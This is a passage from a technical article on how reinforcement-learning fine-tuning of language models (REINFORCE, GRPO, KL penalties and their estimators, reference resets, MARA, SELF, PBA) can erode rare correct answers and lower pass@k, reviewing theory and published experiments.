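In the example, losing B does not reduce the reward, because A is just as good. Losing the rare answer matters more if the common one is slightly worse. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can then nearly eliminate the best answer, even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer. They call this coverage collapse.

Their problem has a single prompt. A small number ε, at most 1/64, sets how close to the maximum reward training has to get.

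| Response | Reward | Probability in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Wrong (about 1/ε different ones) | 0 | 1/2 in total |

This base model is a good starting point because it needs an average of 6 samples to produce a best-scoring response, a figure called its response coverage. A set of 26 samples contains at least one such response 99% of the time.

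At first the expected reward J is about 0.5, so the best and second-best responses have nearly the same advantage. The second-best response is twice as likely, so its logit rises about twice as fast, and its lead grows just as A's did. The logits of the wrong responses hardly move because each one has a tiny probability. These responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response's logit keeps rising, which also makes the best response less likely. During the collapse, the best response's probability relative to the wrong responses grows by at most a factor of about 12, while the second-best response's grows by a factor of about e^(1/(4√ε)).

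Once the second-best response has nearly all the probability, J is almost equal to that response's reward, so the push on it fades. Only the best response still has a clear advantage, about 3ε, but the push on it is that advantage multiplied by its probability, which is close to zero.

The theorem concerns any run that eventually gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there. Before it does, there is a step at which response coverage lies between

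e^(1/(4√ε)) / 7 and 3 · e^(1/(4√ε))

and the expected reward rises throughout the collapse that leads to this step. The result holds for any learning rate up to 0.2 and any strength of KL penalty towards the base model, including none. At a learning rate of 0.2, the bounds work out as follows:

| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the second-best response | 0.997 | 0.9997 |
| Response coverage at the start | 6 | 6 |
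| Response coverage after the collapse | 390 to 8,100 | 10 billion to 220 billion |
| Steps needed with a KL penalty | at least 680 | at least 57 billion |
| Steps needed without one | at least 4 × 10²⁵ | more than 10²⁶⁹ |

Very little reward is at stake. A model that always gives the second-best response earns 0.997 in the first column, and a developer watching the reward curve would think the run had gone almost perfectly. The exponential time is how long it takes to gain the last 0.002 of reward. The loss of coverage is much larger. After the collapse, a developer would need at least 1,800 samples, instead of 26, for a 99% chance of seeing the best response.

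Likelihood training does not get stuck this way in this setting, because its loss is convex in the logits and its gradient on a recorded response does not fade as the response becomes less probable.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, the model always converges to the best response. Its shortfall in reward after t steps is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best response has during the run, so the bound allows slow learning when c is small. If all K responses start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K. For other starting points, c depends on the path training takes. In one of their examples, three responses had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst one started with a probability of 0.94. Training was quick when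 the best response started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, but much slower when those two probabilities were swapped.

In Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, the difficulty comes from a long chain of decisions, each with at most three options that start out equally likely. Each main stage of the chain takes at least roughly as long as the stage two places before it raised to the power 1.5, so the total time grows extremely fast as the chain gets longer. Huang and colleagues' problem has only one decision, and the base model gives the best response one time in six. Other lower bounds for single decisions had relied on a best response that was already rare at the start.

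### Resetting the reference

A KL penalty towards the base model discourages the model from moving far from a distribution with good coverage, but the penalty must be weak if the model is to end up within ε of the maximum reward. Such a model must give the best response a probability of at least 2/3, four times the base model's, while the second-best response ends up no more likely than under the base model. When training converges, the penalty on the best response therefore exceeds the penalty on the second-best by at least β · log 4, where β is the weight of the penalty. The best response's extra reward of 3ε must offset this difference, so β can be at most 3ε / log 4, or about 2.2ε.

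At ε = 0.001, that is a weight of 0.0022. If the best response has become a thousand times rarer than the second-best, the penalty favours it by about 0.013, on top of the 0.003 difference in reward. Both amounts are multiplied by the response's probability in the push on its logit, so that push remains tiny.

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if its reference keeps moving. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model becomes the new reference, and the optimiser then maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that reference. If it solved this problem exactly, the next model would be

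p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward and not on how common it is, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A best-scoring response has the largest factor, so its probability never falls. After t exact rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most β · log(C) / t, where C is the base model's response coverage. With β = 1 and C = 6, about 18,000 rounds guarantee a shortfall below 0.0001.

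In the three-response example with β = 1, one exact round multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e and leaves C's unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.802 for A, 0.0013 for B and 0.196 for C. B is now more likely, but A is still exactly 600 times as likely as B. If the rounds continue, B's probability approaches 1/601, or about 0.0017. Resets therefore stop B's probability from shrinking, but they don't restore it to 5%, its share of the data.

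Real optimisers solve each round only approximately, and errors build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if the KL error in every round is small enough, the shortfall is at most β · log(2C) / T after T rounds. On most prompts (at least 82% for T = 1,000), every intermediate model also gives a best-scoring response at least half as often as the base model did. However, the theorem allows very little error, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per round with C = 6 and 1,000 rounds. The guarantee applies to the combined probability of all best-scoring responses, so a run that kept A and lost B would satisfy it.

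For a simplified form of PPO, the proven bound on the total number of gradient steps grows like 1/ε³, which is a billion at ε = 0.001 before constants. That is far below the 4 × 10²⁵ steps that REINFORCE needs without a penalty. The proof assumes that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, that the reward is linear in the same features, and that each response is a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens.

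Their one experiment is a simulation with exact gradients and 102 responses. To make the plateau easier to see, they lowered the second-best reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16. The target was an expected reward of 0.99:

| Reference for the KL penalty | Steps to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

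The fixed reference had about the strongest penalty that the target allowed. The theory predicts this ordering, but the gap is at most a factor of 14 rather than exponential. The simulation also lacks the noise and parameter sharing of a language model.

Some developers already reset the reference for other reasons. Huang and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and ProRL, a recipe for very long RL runs. ProRL's developers found that the penalty to a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow training. The Kimi models do something similar with a loss that compares each new policy with the latest one. Common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, whereas the theory suggests using a stronger penalty and solving each round more thoroughly. In the simulation, though, ten steps per round worked better than 50 or 100.

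### When the group misses the answer

With exact gradients, the best response eventually recovers, because every step includes a small push towards it. A run that estimates the gradient from samples lacks that push at most steps. At a response coverage of 8,000, only about one in a thousand groups of eight samples contains the best response.

If a correct answer has probability w, a group of G independent samples misses it with probability

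(1 − w)^G

If the correct answer has probability w = 0.01, a group of G = 8 samples has a 92.3% chance of missing it. Doubling the group to 16 lowers that chance to 85%, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing the answer at least once.

When a group doesn't include B, the rare correct answer, the effect on B depends on the responses it does include. If they are all wrong and the rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gets no gradient from the prompt. If they include both A, a common correct answer, and C, a wrong one, GRPO raises A's logit and lowers C's. B's logit doesn't change if each response has its own, so B loses probability much as it did with exact gradients. With five As and three Cs, subtracting the mean reward and taking a step of size 1 would lower B's probability by about 7%.

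A hit, however, has a strong effect. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.5 after dividing by the standard deviation. With w = 0.01, this happens in about one group in 13. Whether the answer survives depends on how often training revisits the prompt and how the answer's probability changes between visits.

Sampling can also separate two answers that start out equal. If A and B are both correct and both have probability 0.3, exact gradients keep them equal. But a sampled group of eight might contain five As, one B and two Cs. Subtracting the mean reward then gives a push of 0.156 on A's logit and 0.031 on B's, so the next group will probably contain more As than Bs. Because the expected push on a correct answer depends on its current probability, A's chance lead then tends to grow.

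### Updates from other prompts

If prompts did not share parameters, a problem whose groups were all wrong would simply stay as it was. In a language model, a step taken for one problem also changes the answers to others. For a small learning rate, Nguyen and colleagues write the effect of training on response y to prompt x as

change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ learning rate × advantage of y × [∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)]

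The bracketed term is the dot product of two gradients. If it is zero, training on the first problem does not affect the second. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to the first problem lowers the probability of y′. When y′ is itself a correct answer, the paper calls this negative interference.

One study used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. At 64 prompts a step, each run covers 32,000 prompts, less than one pass through the data. Each problem therefore comes up at most once, and if the model solves it only 1% of the time, all eight responses will probably be wrong. Meanwhile, hundreds of updates based on other problems change the model.

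Calculating the dot products for a language model would take too much compute, so the researchers sampled four responses per training problem from the base model and directly recorded how each update changed their log-probabilities. As training went on, the changes grew larger, and the correct responses lost more and more probability. Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when the probability of correct solutions fell more.

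Some of the loss of probability would happen even without interference. The base model gives its own samples a higher average log-probability than any other distribution does, so almost any change to the model lowers that average. Correct samples can gain probability if the model becomes more accurate, but they lose it if the model merely settles on one way of writing each solution. The correlation with pass@128 is better evidence that the model was losing the ability to solve some problems, not just some ways of writing the solutions, though it doesn't show that interference caused the loss.

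Nguyen and colleagues argue that interference and sampling together produce a "winner-take-all" effect, in which most of the gradient comes from problems the base model already solves often, and the model gets worse at the rest. They tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by comparing the 64 problems on which accuracy rose most during training with the 64 on which it fell most. As the explanation predicts, the base model gave relatively high probability to correct solutions in the first group and low probability to those in the second.

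Reward training also nearly eliminated a whole method from the Qwen models. Before training, they solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in words. They gradually stopped using code, partly for a reason unrelated to rarity, because words worked better on the training problems and so earned more reward. The damage came from carrying that preference over to questions where code had been more accurate, such as those in Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

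A group with no correct answer could still have varying rewards, because the reward also depended on format. A correct answer in the required format earned 1, a wrong answer in that format −0.5, and anything else −1. When rewards varied in such a group, GRPO would reinforce wrong answers for being in the required format. Some hard problems therefore did contribute gradients, but these did not favour correct answers.

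Clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can move a response's probability, did not prevent the interference. The share of probabilities outside the allowed range stayed stable on the training batches but grew steadily on the recorded base-model responses, as expected, since clipping applies only to responses in the current batch. The researchers argue that the usual KL penalty would also fail, but they trained without one, so they did not test this.

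The proposed remedy, SELF, makes two changes to GRPO. It trains only on problems where the model's greedy response, the one built from the most probable token at each position, is wrong. It also adds a forward KL term, which is an NLL loss on the base model's own responses. Three models were each tested on four test sets, giving 12 comparisons. Compared with the base model, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 in all 12 but lowered pass@k at the largest k in ten. At the largest k, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 and the base model in nine, but its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's in seven. Because SELF makes both changes at once, these results do not show how much each one contributed.

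The three-response example suggests that the two changes protect B against different updates. SELF would skip the prompt because A, the model's most probable response, is correct. This would stop updates from that prompt from widening the gap between A and B. Updates from other prompts could still lower B's probability. Only the forward KL term would counter that, and only if B were among the responses sampled from the base model.

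## Does a KL penalty to the base model bring the sharp penalty back?

Many reward-training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p || p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. Although the KL term contains a logarithm, it penalises an answer whose probability approaches zero less harshly than NLL does. This is because it is a reverse KL, with the base model as the target, so it averages over the current model's outputs.

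### The cost of dropping an answer

Suppose the base model gives an answer probability m, and training removes that answer and scales up all the others in proportion. Every remaining answer is then 1/(1 − m) times as likely as before, so the reverse KL is

−ln(1 − m)

For m = 0.05, the reverse KL is 0.051 nats. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) used β = 0.05 for mathematics problems. At that strength, dropping the answer lowers the objective by 0.0026 units of reward, which a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the pass rate would more than offset. For m = 0.001, the reduction is 0.00005. A forward KL penalty, KL(p₀ || p), would be infinite in both cases.

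Reverse KL can still be large. If a model put all its probability on one exact wording to which the base model assigns probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, the reverse KL would be 100 nats. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty would be 5 units of reward, while a 0/1 checker gives at most 1. So the usual penalty strongly discourages collapse onto a single text but hardly discourages the loss of a rare method.

### A steep slope but a weak pull

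Reverse KL resembles NLL in that its slope is unbounded near zero probability. Each answer contributes p · ln(p/p₀), whose slope, ln(p/p₀) + 1, goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero. When an answer's probability is close enough to zero, raising it therefore lowers the penalty faster than any finite difference in reward can offset, so the exact optimum keeps every answer that the base model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse.

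But training adjusts logits, and softmax multiplies the steep slope by p. The penalty's pull on the logit of answer k is

reverse KL: −β · p(k) · (ln(p(k)/p₀(k)) − KL(p || p₀))

forward KL: β · (p₀(k) − p(k))

The forward-KL pull is the SFT push with the base model in place of the data. The table below shows the pulls for β = 1. The base model gives answer B a probability of 0.05, and the other answers keep their base proportions.

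| B's probability now | Reverse KL | Its pull on B's logit | Forward KL | Its pull on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.0040 | 0.148 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 0.051 | 0.000011 | 0.492 | 0.050 |
| approaching 0 | 0.051 | approaching 0 | no limit | 0.050 |

At one in a million, the reverse-KL pull is about 4,600 times weaker than the forward-KL pull.

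The reverse-KL formula has the same form as the reward push, p · (r − J). In effect, the penalty replaces each answer's reward with r − β · ln(p/p₀). At β = 0.05, an answer whose probability has fallen from 0.05 to one in a million gets a bonus of 0.54. This is large when rewards range from 0 to 1, but the model receives it only when it samples the answer.

### Where the penalised objective leads

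At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged. So r(y) − β · (ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) must be the same for every answer, which gives

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the objective is concave in the probabilities, this is its only maximum. It is also the formula for one exact round of training with reference resets.

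The objective equals −β · KL(p || p*) plus a constant, so maximising it minimises the reverse KL towards p*. Lambert calls p* the "reward-tilted reference".

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(A) / p*(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. So with the model from the three-response example as the base, A stays 600 times as likely as B, however strong the penalty is. The same is true with reference resets.

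With 0/1 rewards, every correct answer is at least as likely at the optimum as under the base model, because the correct answers share the probability that the wrong ones lose. So if a penalised run ends with a lower pass@k than the base model on the run's training prompts, it has not reached the optimum.

A reward gap of d between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by exp(d/β). A gap of 0.1 multiplies them by about 148 at β = 0.02, and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. The worse answer still has a positive probability, as the proof requires, but no one will ever sample it. A strong penalty avoids this but leaves more probability on wrong answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL term only opposes a pressure that comes from expected reward, and that developers have to tune the term carefully.

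### Is "mode-seeking" the right explanation?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that the mode-seeking character of reverse KL, which researchers often blame for lost diversity, does not fully explain it. If a model is flexible enough to match its target p*, the shape of p* affects diversity more than the direction of the KL does. In common settings p* itself is concentrated, either because β is small and rewards vary, or because rewards are equal and the base model strongly prefers one correct answer.

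They checked the ratio formula on a toy distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a base probability of about 0.017, and the other had a reward of 1 and a base probability of about 0.0026. The formula predicts that the preferred peak changes at β = 0.132. In training, the change happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A forward KL penalty has a different optimum:

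p(y) = β · p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards keep their base ratio here too, so changing the direction of the penalty does not make B common.

The two directions are less alike when rewards differ. Suppose the base model gives two answers 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9:

| β | Worse answer's share, reverse KL | Worse answer's share, forward KL |
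|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.5% |

Both targets concentrate as β shrinks, but the worse answer's share falls exponentially under reverse KL and only about in proportion to β under forward KL. Forward KL also leaves more probability on wrong answers. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, the forward-KL optimum leaves 1.9% on the wrong answer, C, while the reverse-KL optimum leaves about one in 700 million. Lee and colleagues object to forward KL for this reason.

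GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. By that standard, a target where B is 1/600 as likely as A has collapsed, even though the base model was just as uneven. When A and B have equal rewards, their argument explains why training does not make B common. B often becomes rarer than it was in the base model because of the vanishing gradients and missed samples described earlier, which their argument does not cover.

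### Raising the reward of rare answers

The ratio formula also gives the reward gap at which two answers become equally likely at the optimum:

r(B) − r(A) = β · ln(p₀(A) / p₀(B))

The method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), creates exactly this gap. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the answer with the highest base probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every answer y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

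r(z) + β · (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

In the example with β = 0.05, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's rises to 1.32. The reverse-KL optimum then gives A and B about half the probability each.

This changes the target distribution but not how texts are sampled. At the first step, the upward push on B's logit is 0.0007 instead of 0.0004, and the model still has to sample B to benefit. The target gives equal probability to each text rather than to each method, so a method that can be worded in more ways gets a larger share.

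In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to output 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. At the optimum, 1 is more likely than 2 at every β, so chance in the sampling probably played a part in the runs that settled on 2. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward, under either direction of the KL penalty.

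The gains were smaller on harder tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then drew ten responses to each of a set of creative prompts:

| Method | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
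| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct responses, so only the forward-KL version clearly produced more distinct responses than RLOO, the method it modifies. Neither version's responses were as diverse in meaning as the base model's.

The chemistry experiments added MARA to REINVENT, an RL method for designing molecules. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. In the main comparison, MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the other. It found more molecules in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered three settings of one REINVENT parameter, two tasks and two score thresholds. Broader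 measures of structural variety hardly changed.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

No one can sum over every possible response, so training estimates the KL from responses that the model has just sampled. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log ratio ln(p/p₀) of each sampled response. Suppose B has fallen from 0.05 to one in a million while the other answers kept their proportions. Every response except B then has the same log ratio, 0.051. If a group doesn't include B, subtracting the group average leaves zero, so the penalty has no effect on that step. B's log ratio is −10.8, but it enters the estimate only if the model samples B.

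Another estimator, K3, has the same average as K1 and usually less noise:

K3 = p₀/p − 1 − ln(p₀/p)

Some implementations subtract the KL estimate from the reward. Others, including GRPO, add it to the loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating an estimate generally does not give the gradient of the KL, because doing so ignores how a change in the model also changes which responses it samples.

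*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out what each combination optimises when the samples come from the current model. K1 in the reward gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, gives the gradient of a forward KL for each next token, given preceding text written by the current model. Vojnovic and Yun's similar result held only near a stable point.

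So GRPO's penalty contains the sharp penalty on average. If answers were single tokens, its average pull on B's logit would be β · (p₀ − p), or nearly 0.05β. But that average depends on the one sample in a million that draws B, which gets a weight of p₀/p = 50,000, and a run that never draws B gets none of this pull. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position would fix this for the next token, but not for text that follows a token the model no longer samples.

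Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five responses per prompt. Putting K3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every penalty strength, and putting K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions.

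With K3 in the loss, the forward KL from the base model stayed lower during training and the model's entropy stayed higher, as one would expect from a penalty that approximates forward KL. This smaller result matters more for coverage, but Shah and colleagues reported average accuracy and not pass@k, so their results do not show whether K3 kept more of the rare correct answers.

### Other divergences as the penalty

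A forward KL penalty can use stored responses drawn from the base model, as SELF does. The penalty then steadily pushes up the probability of each stored response, however improbable it has become. This protects only the responses the developer stored, and a few per prompt will seldom include B.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL's mode-seeking for falling pass@k and tested this kind of replacement. They first sampled eight responses per prompt from the starting model. Prompts that it nearly always solved got only a divergence penalty, computed on a stored correct response. All other prompts got reward training without any penalty. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write database queries, the results were:

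| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The "one answer" columns show results from taking the most probable token at each position. Training used problems from Bird but none from Spider, a separate set of queries. Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16 on Bird, but forward KL did better on Spider.

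A sharp penalty does not explain the Jensen–Shannon results. Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, and dropping an answer with base probability 0.05 adds only 0.018 nats, about a third of what it adds under reverse KL. Its pull on an answer also vanishes as the answer's probability approaches zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.2, against 0.01 for reverse KL, but no weight would make its pull as steady as forward KL's. The forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon methods both also rehearse stored correct responses and exclude the easiest prompts from reward training, which may explain more of the gain than the choice of divergence does.

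Another test supports that reading. When every prompt received both reward training and the Jensen–Shannon penalty, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model's 75.0, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4, slightly below GRPO's. The stored responses now included correct answers to problems that the starting model had solved only once in eight attempts, the answers most at risk.

Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing only the penalty in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after light SFT, and averaged the results over three sets of competition problems:

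| Penalty | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| None | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| Reverse KL | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| Forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| Reverse KL to a reshaped base model | 28.4 | 72.9 |

Forward KL scored 1.3 points higher than reverse KL on pass@256 and the same on pass@1. That gain is small, since results on a single problem set often varied by one to three points between random seeds.

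The last row is SAGE, Lee and colleagues' own method. It keeps reverse KL but multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor q(y), so the optimum becomes proportional to q(y) · p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Two equally rewarded answers no longer have to keep the ratio of their base probabilities. In the version shown, q is larger for responses that pass through points where the model is unsure how to continue. Lee and colleagues also searched correct solutions to AIME problems for keywords that indicate a proof by contradiction. On average, 0.7% of correct solutions contained these keywords before RL, 0.8% after ordinary GRPO and 3.3% with SAGE. A keyword search is a crude way to identify a proof method, but it measures whether a rare kind of solution survives more directly than pass@256 does.

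## Do models tuned on reward lose rare correct answers?

Models tuned on reward often lose rare correct answers to mathematics problems, at least in the sense that hundreds of samples no longer produce an answer that the base model used to find. The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after RLVR over a wide range of k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on questions about images.

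With one attempt, the RL models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another comparison, the base model overtook an RL model that had been nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions because they weight problems differently. If a model's success rate on a problem drops from 2% to zero, pass@1 on that problem falls by 2 points and pass@256 by 99. Raising the success rate on another problem from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to its pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@256. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time and the number that it never solved.

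Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23. The two models' pass@k curves also crossed on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

The six RL algorithms tested gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, but the base model still scored higher at large k in both cases. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is hard to explain if the penalty protects coverage.

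Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models, but the evidence for this is weaker. On AIME 2024, the problems the RL model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's responses, but that test covered only two problems, with 16 responses to each.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the same crossing for Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 means the model solved 19 of the 30 test problems instead of 20, which could easily be chance. Verma treated the result as a good enough reason to cancel a longer run, but not as a general law.

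### More training on the same problems

How long training lasts makes a large difference. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. These are the averages over OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and Minerva:

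| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The first five epochs produced almost all of the gain in pass@1 and about half of the drop in pass@256. The next fifteen raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points.

Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model already solves almost every time within 256 samples. If one response in a group of eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1. More training on such a problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's probability on fewer responses. By the end of the run, problems with seven or eight correct responses out of eight made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

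Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide gains, though some of those gains must be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, so it may look newly solved in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed.

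### Problems that the base model rarely solves

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) investigated which problems account for the loss. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set, in three runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The last row of the table shows Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA).

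| Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with PBA | 29.0 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

All three GRPO runs scored below the base model at k = 256, but the average loss was only 0.8 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. On MATH500, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2.

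Zhou then sorted a separate set of 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. "Boundary" problems had a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 0.4, which puts their success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by an average of 39 points, with individual runs ranging from 36 to 42. A group of eight samples usually misses correct answers this rare, so a loss on these problems fits the sampling account.

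The size of the loss is harder to accept. Zhou counts an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the GRPO model did not, but only 201 boundary problems in the whole diagnostic set, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 39-point fall also fits poorly with the test results. The base model's pass@k rises from 39% to 69% between 16 and 256 samples, so a large share of the test problems are probably boundary problems. If a quarter of them were, a 39-point fall on those would lower the overall pass@256 by about ten points. Gains on other problems would have to make up nearly all of that, but Zhou found almost no new successes on problems the base model couldn't solve.

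PBA draws eight responses to each prompt from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the prompt gets no reward training, only a KL penalty that holds the model near the base. About 70% of prompts fell into the protected group. Zhou also tried simpler alternatives, each in a single run:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
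|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| KL penalty on every prompt | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| KL penalty on a random 70% of prompts | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| Protected prompts left out | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Stopping at step 300 gave the same pass@1 as the full run, so the last 700 steps only reduced coverage. This is consistent with the 20-epoch experiment. Leaving out the prompts that PBA protects was alone enough to remove more than half of the boundary loss, and the penalty on those prompts removed the rest.

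The penalty is a reverse KL estimated from the current model's own samples, so it has almost no effect on an answer that has become very rare. Zhou acknowledges this and applies the penalty from the start, while the model still samples the rare answers. The evidence comes from one author, one model family and two mathematics test sets, and nobody has yet repeated the simpler alternatives with other seeds.

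### A theory of the price

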